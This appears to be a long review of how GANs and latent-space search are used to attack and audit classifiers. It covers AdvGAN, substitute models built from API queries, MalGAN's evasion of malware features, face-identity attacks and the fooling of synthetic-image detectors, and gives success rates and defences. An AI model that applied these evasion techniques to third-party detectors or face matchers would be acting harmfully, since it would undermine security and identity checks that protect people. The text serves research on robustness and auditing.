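# Generative adversarial networks as tools for probing and breaking deployed AI systems

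## What are generative adversarial networks, and what does probing a deployed system involve?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together to produce realistic synthetic data, most often images. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mix of real and generated images and learns to tell them apart. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes, and over many rounds the generated images come to resemble the real ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014).

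A generator that can produce any number of plausible faces or street scenes can also supply test cases for other AI systems. A tester can send the generated images to a target system, such as a face matcher or a content filter, and look for the ones that the target gets wrong. Each input sent is a query. The target is a deployed system if people outside the developer's laboratory use it as a product, service or app, and a third-party system if the tester neither owns nor operates it. These distinctions matter because researchers have often described experiments on their own models as attacks on "real-world" systems.

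### How a GAN learns

The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers and returns an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and returns one number, D(x), an estimate of the probability that x came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, whose competition improves both sides. A single quantity keeps score:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

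E is the average over real images in the first term and over random vectors in the second. V is high when the discriminator rates real images near 1 and synthetic ones near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. This is a minimax game, in which the generator minimises the highest V the discriminator can reach.

One round of training runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of random vectors and run the generator on them. Draw an equal number of real images from the training set.
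2. Run the discriminator on both batches and compute the gradient, that is, how V would change with a small change in each of the discriminator's parameters. Shift those parameters slightly in the direction that raises V.
3. Draw a fresh batch of random vectors, generate images from them and run the discriminator on the result.
4. Trace the gradient back through the discriminator, leaving its parameters alone, and into the generator. Shift the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers V.

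The discriminator may take several steps for each one of the generator's. Goodfellow and colleagues used one, which takes the least computation. In practice, they also changed the generator's objective from minimizing log(1 − D(G(z))) to maximizing log D(G(z)). Early in training, the synthetic images are so poor that D(G(z)) is close to zero, where log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat and gives the generator hardly any signal. The new objective pushes the generator in the same direction but has a much steeper slope, 99 times as steep at D(G(z)) = 0.01.

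The fourth step matters most for probing because it improves the generator using a gradient passed back through another network. If a tester can obtain the gradients of somebody else's classifier, they can add that classifier alongside the discriminator, and the same step can train the generator to produce images that the classifier gets wrong.

In theory, training ends with generated images that follow the same distribution as real ones. For any fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the probability densities of real and generated images. If the two distributions match, this output is ½ everywhere and V equals −log 4 (about −1.39), the lowest value a generator can reach against the best discriminator. The proof of convergence assumes that the networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum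 at every step, but neither is true in real training. A generator that trains too far ahead of its discriminator may collapse, giving the same image for many different vectors. A tester using a collapsed generator will miss some of the inputs on which a target might fail. A GAN also has no explicit formula for p_g, so when it finds an input that causes a failure, the tester cannot tell from the GAN how often such an input would occur in ordinary use.

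### Steering the output

The vectors z form the generator's latent space. Nearby vectors usually give similar images, so moving through the space changes the image gradually. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved along a straight line in it, one handwritten digit turned into another.

A plain GAN gives the user no control over what it generates. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fed a label to both the generator and the discriminator, so that the discriminator judged whether an image was realistic given its label. Their conditional GAN could generate a chosen handwritten digit, though they offered it as a proof of concept and it scored below the unconditional version. The extra input can also be an image, in which case the generator alters an existing picture instead of creating a new one.

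*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, a redesigned generator that gives finer control over the image. The paper illustrates the difficulty of changing one feature at a time with a training set that contains no long-haired men. Every random vector z has to yield a plausible image, so the latent space bends around the missing combination, and a step towards "more masculine" may also shorten the hair. StyleGAN adds a small network that converts z into a second vector, w, also of 512 numbers. Because w doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, training can straighten out much of the bending. The vector w then sets the strength of image features at each of the generator's 18 layers. When Karras and colleagues copied these settings from one generated face to another, the coarsest layers changed pose, face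 shape and eyeglasses, the middle layers changed smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest layers mainly changed the colour scheme.

The individual style settings give even closer control. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, counted 9,088 of them in StyleGAN2, the successor model, at a resolution of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Many changed only one thing. For example, separate settings controlled whether an ear showed, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. Wu and colleagues generated portraits from 500,000 latent vectors, labelled them with 40 attribute classifiers, and scored how far each dimension captured at most one attribute. Out of a maximum of 1, z scored 0.31, w 0.54 and the style settings 0.75. Finding the setting for a chosen attribute typically took only 10 to 30 example images. These results make one-attribute edits practical,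 but the style settings score below the maximum and the classifiers make errors, so someone still has to check the edited faces for unintended changes.

The generator invented all the faces discussed so far. To edit a photograph of a real person, the tester must first find a latent vector from which the generator reproduces it. This step is called inversion. One method searches for the vector by adjusting it until the output matches the photograph. Another trains an encoder, a network that maps a photograph to a vector in one pass. A single w cannot reproduce every face accurately, so common practice is to use 18, one per layer. Richardson, Alaluf and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding in Style*, built an encoder that took about 0.1 seconds, against 182 seconds for the search. However, its reconstructions resembled the originals less, with a similarity score of 0.56 from a face recognition network,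 compared with 0.77 for the search.

As a second drawback, Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) found in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* that the 18 vectors reproduce a photograph best when they stray from the region in which the generator was trained, but that edits made outside that region look worse. Their encoder stays close to the region, so its reconstructions match the photograph slightly less well. Anyone testing a face matcher this way should compare the edited image with the unedited reconstruction rather than with the photograph, so that reconstruction errors aren't mistaken for effects of the edit.

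### Adversarial examples, failures and bias

The word "adversarial" has another meaning in this field, slightly older than the GAN. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the target give a wrong output while a person still sees the right answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that made the classifier assign x + r to l. Changes that a viewer could hardly see made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a set of varied pictures "ostrich".

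Szegedy and colleagues also found that an example made for one network often works on another, though the success rate varied widely. Between two of their multi-layer digit classifiers, transferred examples caused errors in 6.6% of cases in one direction and 20.3% in the other, while larger random noise caused none. All of these networks were research models. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed both the weakness and the transfer to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks.

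Early work defined an adversarial example by its closeness to an original. A generator can produce a face without an original, so this report defines an adversarial example by what a person sees in it.

A failure is a broader category that includes any wrong output on an input the system ought to handle, whether or not anyone designed the input to cause it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does not cover ordinary inaccuracy, though this is often the main concern for someone who wants to know whether a product works. Bias is a systematic difference in errors or treatment between groups of people, such as when a face matcher rejects more genuine matches for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. An audit is a systematic test of a system's errors or biases, often by someone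 other than its developer. In manual red-teaming, people try by hand to make a system fail or cause harm, guided by their own ideas of where it is weak.

### What the tester can see

A tester with white-box access can see the target's parameters and gradients, while a tester with black-box access sees only its outputs. Vassilev and colleagues add a grey area between the two, such as when a tester knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) further distinguishes black-box systems that return a score for each possible answer from those that return only the final decision.

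A tester might send an imaginary service that sorts faces into "adult" and "minor" a photograph of a 20-year-old woman in glasses, then a version from which a generator has removed the glasses.

| Access | Reply to the photograph | Reply without the glasses |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | adult 0.81, minor 0.19, and the gradient: how a small change in each pixel value would move the scores | adult 0.64, minor 0.36, and a new gradient |
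| Scores only | adult 0.81, minor 0.19 | adult 0.64, minor 0.36 |
| Top label only | adult | adult |

A tester who has the gradient knows immediately which way to change every pixel. A tester who has only the scores can see the effect of the glasses, and can estimate a gradient by nudging the input and watching the scores change. But a colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has 3,145,728 values, and nudging them one at a time takes about as many queries. StyleGAN's latent vector has only 512 values, which is a good reason to search there instead. If the system returns only the top label, the two replies are identical, and the tester cannot tell whether the glasses had a large effect, a small one or none.

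A patient tester can still attack a system that returns only its top label. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes one approach, which is to train a substitute model that imitates the target, compute gradients on the substitute, and rely on the resulting attacks transferring to the target. The Boundary Attack, developed by Brendel and colleagues, needs no substitute. It starts from an image that the target already gets wrong, takes small random steps towards the original image, and keeps only the steps after which the answer is still wrong. On VGG-19, a public image classifier, the resulting changes were about half the size of those from one standard gradient method and one and a half times the size of those from another, measured by median squared distance. Brendel and colleagues also applied the attack to two deployed third-party models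 on Clarifai, a commercial service, one for recognising brands and one for celebrities.

For measuring bias, the top label is less of a handicap. An error rate requires only the target's answers and the right ones.

### Three ways to use a generator

Generators enter this work in three ways, which differ in what the tester changes.

- **Training against the target.** The target's output becomes part of the generator's training, as in AdvGAN, a method that learns to add a small perturbation to any image it receives. Training needs gradients, from the target or from a substitute, but afterwards each new attack takes a single pass through the generator.
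- **Searching a fixed generator.** The tester leaves the generator as it is and looks through its latent space for vectors whose images the target gets wrong. Scores can guide the search. It can reach only the kinds of image that the generator has learned to make.
- **Editing one attribute.** The tester changes the glasses, the age or the skin tone in an image and checks whether the target's output changes with it. The result is a counterfactual image, and its purpose is to show what the target relies on, even where the target makes no mistake.

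None of these requires a GAN. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that GANs led text-to-image generation for a long time, and they are still used where a compact latent space is useful. For example, *Parameterization method of reservoir properties for ensemble-based data assimilation* (2026) applies StyleGAN's latent space to images of underground rock. But much probing now uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step, or language models, which can write test inputs as text, instead. "Generative methods" here means all three.

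## How is a generator trained to fool a classifier it can only query?

A deployed classifier rarely exposes the gradients needed to train a generator, so the standard solution is to train the generator against a substitute model. Researchers developed the main versions of this method between 2016 and 2019, using small images, lists of program features and short texts, and mostly attacked classifiers they had trained themselves. Newer attacks use better generators and are tested on harder images, but they still depend on how closely the substitute matches the target.

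### The loss that trains the generator

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced AdvGAN, which is easiest to follow in the case where the target's gradients are available. The generator takes an ordinary image x and outputs a perturbation G(x), a small change to each pixel. The altered image x + G(x) then goes to two networks. The discriminator D compares it with unaltered images, and the target classifier f labels it. To make f give a chosen wrong label t, training looks for the generator that minimises

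L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge

- L_adv = E[ℓ_f(x + G(x), t)] is the fooling term. The loss ℓ_f is low when f gives the altered image the label t.
- L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] is the realism term. It is the ordinary GAN score, with altered images in place of invented ones.
- L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)] is the size limit. It stays at zero while the overall size of the perturbation is below c, and grows with any excess.

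The weights α and β set how much realism and a small perturbation matter relative to fooling the classifier. The experiments also capped how much each pixel could change. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the cap was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. AdvGAN fooled its MNIST target 98.3% of the time with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator, so the realism term did not lower the attack's success rate.

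Xiao and colleagues also tried larger photographs. AdvGAN made Inception-v3, a public image classifier, give the chosen wrong label for all 100 test images under a much tighter cap of 0.01. When people saw an original and its altered version for two seconds, they picked the altered one as more realistic in 49.4% of 500 comparisons, about what guessing would give.

A trained generator's main advantage is speed. Most strong attacks solve a new optimisation problem for every image, repeatedly computing the target's gradient. AdvGAN does this work once, during training, when it learns a general rule for altering any image of the same kind. It made 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, while an optimisation-based attack took more than three hours. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss,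 took 0.06 seconds.

Those times leave out training, which Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) measured in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*. Their attack network, Tricker, alters AI-generated images so that detectors classify them as real. It trained in under 2.5 hours on average and then took about 13 milliseconds per image. MIG, an attack that works image by image, took between 0.37 and 15.78 seconds per image, depending on the detector. Tricker's time savings made up for its training time after 608 images for the slowest detector and 7,956 for the fastest. A tester who wants a few hundred images therefore has little reason to train a generator for speed alone.

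### Building a substitute from labels

The fooling term needs the gradient of the target classifier f, which an attacker with only black-box access can't compute. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) had already shown how to build a substitute for f using only the top label f returns for each input, without a GAN.

1. Collect a small set of plausible inputs, such as 100 handwritten digits, and query the target for a label for each.
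2. Train the substitute on these pairs.
3. For each input, use the substitute's own gradient to find the direction in which its output for that label changes, and take a small step that way to make a new input.
4. Query the target for the new labels, add them to the set and train again.

Each round doubles the set. The third step concentrates queries where the target's answer is likely to change, which is the part of its behaviour an attacker needs to copy. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn.

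The substitute doesn't have to be very accurate. One substitute for a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, yet the target misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on it with FGSM. Another substitute, which started from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, reached 67.00% accuracy, and the target still misclassified 78.72% of its examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of such examples after only 800 queries each.

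Papernot and colleagues got these figures by attacking digit classifiers that existed only in their own accounts, not Amazon's or Google's own products. They uploaded MNIST to each company's service, which trained a classifier automatically. They couldn't see inside the models, so the test of black-box access was fair. They also disclosed the attacks to all three companies.

Researchers only partly understand why an adversarial example made on one model works on another. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this transfer to the models' linear behaviour. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites work that found similar perturbations across related architectures. If this similarity explains transfer, a substitute is useful to the extent that it is sensitive to the same changes as the target, regardless of its accuracy.

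### Updating the substitute along with the generator

Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of combining a substitute with AdvGAN. In static distillation, they queried the target on a set of ordinary images, trained the substitute to match its outputs, and then left the substitute alone while the generator trained against it. In dynamic distillation, they alternated between two updates:

1. Hold the substitute fixed, and update the generator and discriminator using the AdvGAN loss.
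2. Hold the generator fixed, send its latest altered images to the target, and update the substitute on the target's answers to both these and the originals.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and attacks on it could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Target | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
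|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The gap probably arises because a static substitute has learned the target's behaviour only on ordinary images. The generator searches for changes to images that make the substitute misclassify them, and many of the easiest changes exploit flaws that the target doesn't share. As training continues, the altered images move further from the ones used to train the substitute. Dynamic distillation sends these altered images to the target and trains the substitute on the answers. Where the target still classifies an image correctly, the substitute learns to do so too, and the generator has to look for a flaw that both models share.

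The result for model C fits this explanation. The substitute had the same architecture as model C, so the two probably shared more flaws from the start, and static distillation trailed by only 6.7 points.

The experimenters controlled all five targets, which were research models, and chose to treat them as black boxes. Dynamic distillation also needs new answers from the target throughout training, and these would be much harder to get from a commercial service that charges for queries or limits them.

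### Malware features are not malware

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, applied the same idea to malware detection. They represented each program as a vector of zeros and ones recording which of 160 system functions it calls. Their generator, MalGAN, takes a malicious program's vector and some random numbers, and changes some of the zeros to ones. It never changes a one to a zero, because a program that loses a function may stop working. A substitute detector learns from the target's labels and supplies the gradient used to train the generator. This detector also replaces the discriminator, so no part of the training checks whether the new vector resembles that of a real program.

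Hu and Tan trained all six target detectors themselves on data from 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malicious. When they trained MalGAN and the detectors on separate data, the detection rate on test samples fell from 94.95% to 0.80% for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The rate fell from 91.97% to 2.11% for a single decision tree and to 0.01% or lower for the other four detectors.

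An older method, which changes one feature at a time by following a substitute's gradient, did far worse than MalGAN. With a substitute trained only on the original data, the random forest still detected 90.96% of the altered test samples. Retraining the substitute on altered samples cut detection to 46.18% on the training set but left it at 90.12% on the test set. MalGAN therefore succeeded not only because it updated its substitute, but also because its generator learned a rule that carried over to samples it hadn't seen.

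The obvious defence is to retrain the detector on the generator's output. Hu and Tan did this with the random forest, which then detected all of MalGAN's vectors. When they retrained MalGAN, detection dropped back to zero. They repeated this for ten rounds with the same result each time, and concluded that machine-learning detectors can hardly work against such an attack.

That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, because Hu and Tan altered vectors and never built a program or tested an antivirus product. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains the general problem. A detector converts a program z into a feature vector x, but there is usually no procedure for converting an altered vector x + δ back into a program. Even a program that comes close must meet four constraints: the attacker must be able to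 make the change automatically, the program must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive preprocessing such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these constraints causes further feature changes, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features (η). The finished program has the features x + δ + η, and η can move the detector's score in either direction. They prove that a successful attack on feature vectors is necessary but not sufficient for a working attack on real programs. MalGAN achieves only the attack on feature vectors.

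The objection largely doesn't apply to images, because an attacker can change any pixel independently of the others. An altered vector is already an altered picture, so AdvGAN's results apply directly to image files.

Malware detectors can still be evaded. Pierazzi and colleagues later modified Android apps so that they evaded both DREBIN, a well-known research detector, and a hardened version of it. They worked in a laboratory and assumed full knowledge of the detector, but their evidence that such detectors are weak is much better than MalGAN's.

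### Making a few queries go further

Query limits are a practical obstacle to every method so far. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data* (Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2019) used a GAN to get round them. The target was a real third-party service, DatumBox's public text classifier, which labelled passages subjective or objective and allowed 1,000 calls a day under a free licence. The GAN generated extra training data for the substitute but produced no attacks itself.

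Shi and colleagues sent random tweets to DatumBox and trained a substitute classifier on the labels it returned. When trained on 3,000 labelled tweets, the substitute disagreed with DatumBox on 25.8% of test tweets. With only 100, it disagreed on 45.0%, little better than random guessing. They then trained a conditional GAN on the word counts of those 100 tweets and used it to generate new labelled samples. Adding 100 synthetic samples to the substitute's training data reduced disagreement to 27.4%, but adding 300 reduced it only to 31.8%, probably because the generator's labels don't always match the ones DatumBox would have given.

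The improvement over 45.0% is too large to be chance. The near-tie with 3,000 real tweets is less certain, since the smaller substitutes were tested on only 500 tweets, which leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points. The GAN's only information about DatumBox came from the same 100 labels, so it can only have helped the substitute make better use of them. A simpler classifier might have done some of that without a GAN, since Shi and colleagues note that deep networks need much more data than methods such as naive Bayes.

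In the study, Shi and colleagues made only a rough copy of a deployed system, DatumBox. They did not measure whether the substitute helped to fool DatumBox, because they had no independent record of which tweets were really subjective. Copying a model through its API also raises legal questions, even if no attack follows.

### How defences fare

An attack's success rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the type of model and the stage of its life cycle. It also describes mitigations. Early results on defences look quite different once the attacker's knowledge is clear.

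The most successful early defence was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. AdvGAN's success rates against models trained this way were between 5.6% and 29.5%, compared with at least 90% against undefended digit classifiers. These rates were still generally higher than those of rival attacks. Xiao and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about the defence, so an attacker who did might have done better.

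AdvGAN's best-known result is first place in a public contest to attack an adversarially trained MNIST classifier. Its score of 92.76% is the accuracy the classifier kept under attack, so a lower score is better for the attacker. The classifier misclassified 7.24% of digits under this black-box attack, and 11.07% when AdvGAN had access to the model itself.

Adversarial training protects a classifier only up to about the perturbation size used in training. Papernot and colleagues trained one digit classifier on perturbations of 0.15 and another on 0.3, then attacked both at 0.3 using examples crafted on a substitute model. The first misclassified 38.54% of the examples and the second 1.31%. When they attacked the first classifier directly through its own gradients, using white-box FGSM, it misclassified only 10.12%. Training had made its gradients less useful to an attacker without removing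 the errors, an effect known as gradient masking. A developer who tested the classifier only with that attack would have underestimated its error rate by a factor of nearly four.

GANs have also served as defences. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) trains a generator on clean images, uses inversion to find the closest match it can produce for each incoming image, and gives the classifier that match instead. A generator that has seen only clean images should be unable to reproduce the adversarial perturbation. The paper's black-box tests used adversarial examples made with FGSM on a substitute model, not a trained attack generator. DiffPure, a more recent defence, cleans images with a diffusion model.

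*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of attacks on current defences. It tests seven generation-based attacks, including a descendant of AdvGAN, on 1,000 photographs. The attacks relied on transfer alone, without querying the target. Against undefended models, the best attack on average, LTP, caused errors on 98.8% of images for Inception-v3 but only 53.5% for a vision transformer, a newer type of architecture.

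The next table shows the percentage of images that five defended research models misclassified. The percentages include images that a model would have misclassified without an attack, so I-FGSM, a basic attack that transfers poorly, is a rough baseline. DRA is a strong attack that uses no generator.

| Defence | I-FGSM | Best of the seven generation-based attacks | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 39.7 | 45.7 | 70.8 |
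| HGD (removes noise with a trained network) | 5.9 | 97.3 | 93.2 |
| Randomised smoothing (averages over noisy copies) | 26.2 | 39.7 | 85.7 |
| NRP (purifies the image with a trained network) | 42.3 | 70.8 | 86.4 |
| DiffPure | 8.7 | 46.9 | 75.3 |

HGD failed badly against the best generator. Adversarial training held up well, with at most six percentage points more errors than the baseline. But the adversarially trained model gets about 40% of images wrong even under a weak attack, so the training that makes it robust probably also causes mistakes on clean images. The DRA results are more worrying. DRA fine-tunes the substitute before attacking it, and it beat every generator on four of the five defences. A defence that withstands trained generators may therefore still fail against other attacks, and improving the substitute can matter more than using a generator.

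*NAT* (2025) reports that earlier trained generators, including LTP, often add the same pattern whatever the input, so testing a system with thousands of their images may expose only one weakness. NAT trains generators against individual neurons to get more varied perturbations, and it outperformed earlier methods across more than 40 public image classifiers.

Tricker's results show how much less effective an attack can be when it is trained on a poorly chosen substitute. Before any attack, the four detectors that Awad and colleagues tested caught 90.36% of synthetic images on average. Tricker cut this to 0.71% on the detector it had trained against, but detectors it had not trained against still caught 67.96% on average. Transfer also depended on which detector was used for training. When Tricker trained against a detector called RINE, another detector, GramNet, caught 6.20% of the altered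 images. When it trained against GramNet, RINE caught 96.36%.

JPEG compression, which many online platforms apply to uploads, weakened the attack further. After compression, the detection rate of the detector Tricker had trained against rose back to 32.15%. The other detectors caught 54.78% of compressed images with Tricker's changes and 55.07% of those without them, so the attack had almost no effect beyond that of compression. All four were research detectors, and Awad and colleagues did not test adversarial training, combinations of detectors or any deployed service.

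## How does searching a trained generator find inputs that a system gets wrong?

AdvGAN and similar attacks make a small change to an existing picture. Searching a trained generator's latent space can change the whole picture or produce one from scratch, so it can find failures on images very different from any existing one.

A picture of a 7 still shows a 7 after a tiny pixel change, but an image generated as a 7 may look like a 1. A classifier that labels it a 1 has then made no mistake, so the tester has to check what the image shows as well as the target's output.

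Such searches have found inputs that defended research models and licensed fingerprint matchers get wrong. They do much worse when the tester can't optimise against the target itself. The few tests on deployed services are small.

### Searching near an existing input

Pixel noise of the kind an attacker adds seldom occurs by accident, so it tells a developer little about how a classifier will behave in ordinary use. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for realistic variations instead. They trained a GAN on unlabelled data, along with an inverter I, a network that maps an input x to a latent vector I(x). For a classifier f and generator G, they then searched for

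z* = argmin ‖z̃ − I(x)‖, subject to f(G(z̃)) ≠ f(x)

This is the latent vector closest to that of the original input whose image gets a different answer. G(z*) is the natural adversarial example.

The simplest version of the search draws 5,000 random vectors close to I(x), generates an image from each and runs the classifier on the images. If no label changes, it moves 0.01 further out and tries again. Once some labels change, it keeps the vector nearest to I(x) that changed the label. The search needs only the classifier's top label, so it also works on classifiers that have no gradients, such as random forests.

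But it uses many queries. Against LeNet, a network that classified 98.71% of test digits correctly, the nearest example was 1.61 away on average. At 5,000 queries for every 0.01 of distance, the simple search would need about 800,000 queries for one digit. A coarse-to-fine version ran about four times as fast, which still implies roughly 200,000 queries. Zhao and colleagues could make that many because they had trained the digit classifiers themselves.

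The distance to the nearest example averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet. Across 80 digit classifiers, this distance rose with test accuracy, so a tester could use it to rank black-box classifiers without any labelled data.

It can be unclear whether the system's new answer is wrong. In a test on photographs of churches and towers, the search changed the answer from "church" to "tower" by sharpening a roof, narrowing a building or turning a tree into a tower, and a person might well agree with the new answer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a small step in latent space leaves the true class unchanged. In their pilot study, people thought that 88% of the examples made against the random forest and 71% of those made against LeNet looked handwritten. Zhao and colleagues asked them how natural the images looked and how close they were to the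 originals, but not which digit they showed.

The same paper describes an early attempt to probe a deployed third-party system, Google Translate, as it stood on October 15, 2017. Translations have no class label to check, so Zhao and colleagues wrote a test that flagged any English sentence with two verbs whose German translation kept only one. By searching through variations of ordinary sentences, they found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation left out "eating". They give a handful of such examples but no failure rate, so the result points to a weakness in that version without showing how common it was.

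### Making inputs from scratch

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped the original input. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image x for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label a person would give and f(x) is the classifier's label. They give the example of a stop sign manufactured to fool a car, which could differ from every existing sign in font and size as long as people still recognise it.

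Their generator takes a random vector z and a label, so it can produce, say, a chosen digit. To make an image of class y_source that the target labels y_target, the search adjusts z to minimise

L = L₀ + λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | G(z, y_source)) is the fooling term. It falls as the target becomes more confident in the wrong label.
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) keeps each of the m numbers in z within about ε of a random starting vector z⁰. Without it, the search might arrive at the same image every time. A new starting vector for each attempt gives varied results.
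- L₂ = −log c(y_source | G(z, y_source)) keeps the image in its intended class. Here c is a second classifier, trained as part of the GAN, and the term is low when c still recognises the source class.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. The search follows the gradient of L, so it requires white-box access to the target.

Song and colleagues explain the search's success the same way others had explained pixel attacks. If the target's score changes roughly linearly with z, small shifts in each of z's m numbers add up to a large change in the score.

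The term L₂ can't guarantee that an image shows the intended class, because c is another neural network and may make the same mistakes as the target. Song and colleagues therefore paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label the images. Five people labeled each image and could answer "N/A" if it looked like nothing in particular. An attack counted as successful only if the majority chose the intended class. On ordinary handwritten digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

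The raters' judgements clearly affected the results of the tests on certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the classifier's answer on a given image. Song and colleagues attacked two certified digit classifiers with 1,000 generated images per digit. They kept only images that the classifier got wrong, so the success rate is the share that people assigned to the intended digit, which was 86.6% for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. For the digit 1, the shares were 48.3% and 57.3%, so in about half of those apparent failures the generator had not produced an image that people recognised as a 1.

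The proofs had shown that pixel attacks could succeed at most 35.0% and 5.8% of the time for perturbations of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new results don't contradict the proofs, because the proofs cover only images close to a given real one, and the generated digits didn't have to be close to any real image.

A pixel attack can also beat these defences if it makes larger changes, but people notice them. With perturbations of 0.31, a standard gradient attack succeeded 86.0% of the time against the first classifier. Raters shown one of its images beside a real digit picked out the altered one 92.9% of the time. They picked out the generated digits less often, 76.8% of the time, but still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

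Adversarial training did no better than certification. The table shows the percentage success rates against three adversarially trained research models. PGD applies the fast gradient sign method repeatedly.

| Target's task | PGD | Search of the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.4 | 85.2 |
| Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 59.9 | 84.2 |
| Gender in celebrity photographs (CelebA) | 20.5 | 91.1 |

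The two columns are only loosely comparable, because PGD's changes were strictly limited in size and the generator's were not, and because the generator had to cause a particular wrong answer while PGD could cause any. Even so, the gap shows that these models had learned to resist little besides small changes.

The images were much less effective against other classifiers. Song and colleagues tested the images that had fooled the adversarially trained digit model on five other classifiers, which still classified between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly. When the attack also added pixel noise of up to 0.3, the range fell to between 63.0% and 84.9%. Most of the images were therefore specific to the model used in the search.

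### A search that needs only the top label

In *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, Na, Ji and Kim (2022) reduced the number of queries enough to try the attack on a commercial service. Their attacker, using a method called Latent-HSJA, starts with photographs of two people and searches for an image that looks like person A, the source, but that the target system identifies as person B. The method minimises the distance between the latent vectors w_src and w_adv, subject to F(G(w_adv)) = B, where G is the generator and F returns the target system's top label.

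1. Encode both photographs as StyleGAN2 latent vectors, and check that the target still recognises the generator's version of B.
2. Start from B's vector and move towards A's, halving the interval each time, to find the point just before the label changes.
3. Send small random variations of that point to the target. The variations that keep the label B, compared with those that lose it, show which direction leads away from the boundary.
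4. Take a step in that direction, then move towards A again until the label is about to change. Repeat until the queries run out.

This is HopSkipJump (HSJA), a more efficient successor to the Boundary Attack, applied to latent vectors of 18 × 512 numbers instead of pixels.

Na and colleagues report that the attack always succeeds, which follows from its design. It begins with a face that the target already identifies as B and rejects any step that would lose that label. An attacker who stopped immediately would also have a 100% success rate, even though the image would still be a picture of B. The meaningful measure is how closely the final image resembles A.

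The researchers tested Latent-HSJA on a classifier they had trained to recognise 307 celebrities, with 87.82% accuracy. The table compares it with ordinary HSJA, which works on pixels. SIM measures the similarity between faces (higher is better), and LPIPS measures the visible difference between two images (lower is better).

| Queries | SIM, latent | SIM, pixels | LPIPS, latent | LPIPS, pixels |
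|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.665 | 0.538 | 0.164 | 0.313 |
| 1,000 | 0.719 | 0.569 | 0.119 | 0.287 |
| 5,000 | 0.797 | 0.728 | 0.061 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| 20,000 | 0.819 | 0.895 | 0.049 | 0.029 |

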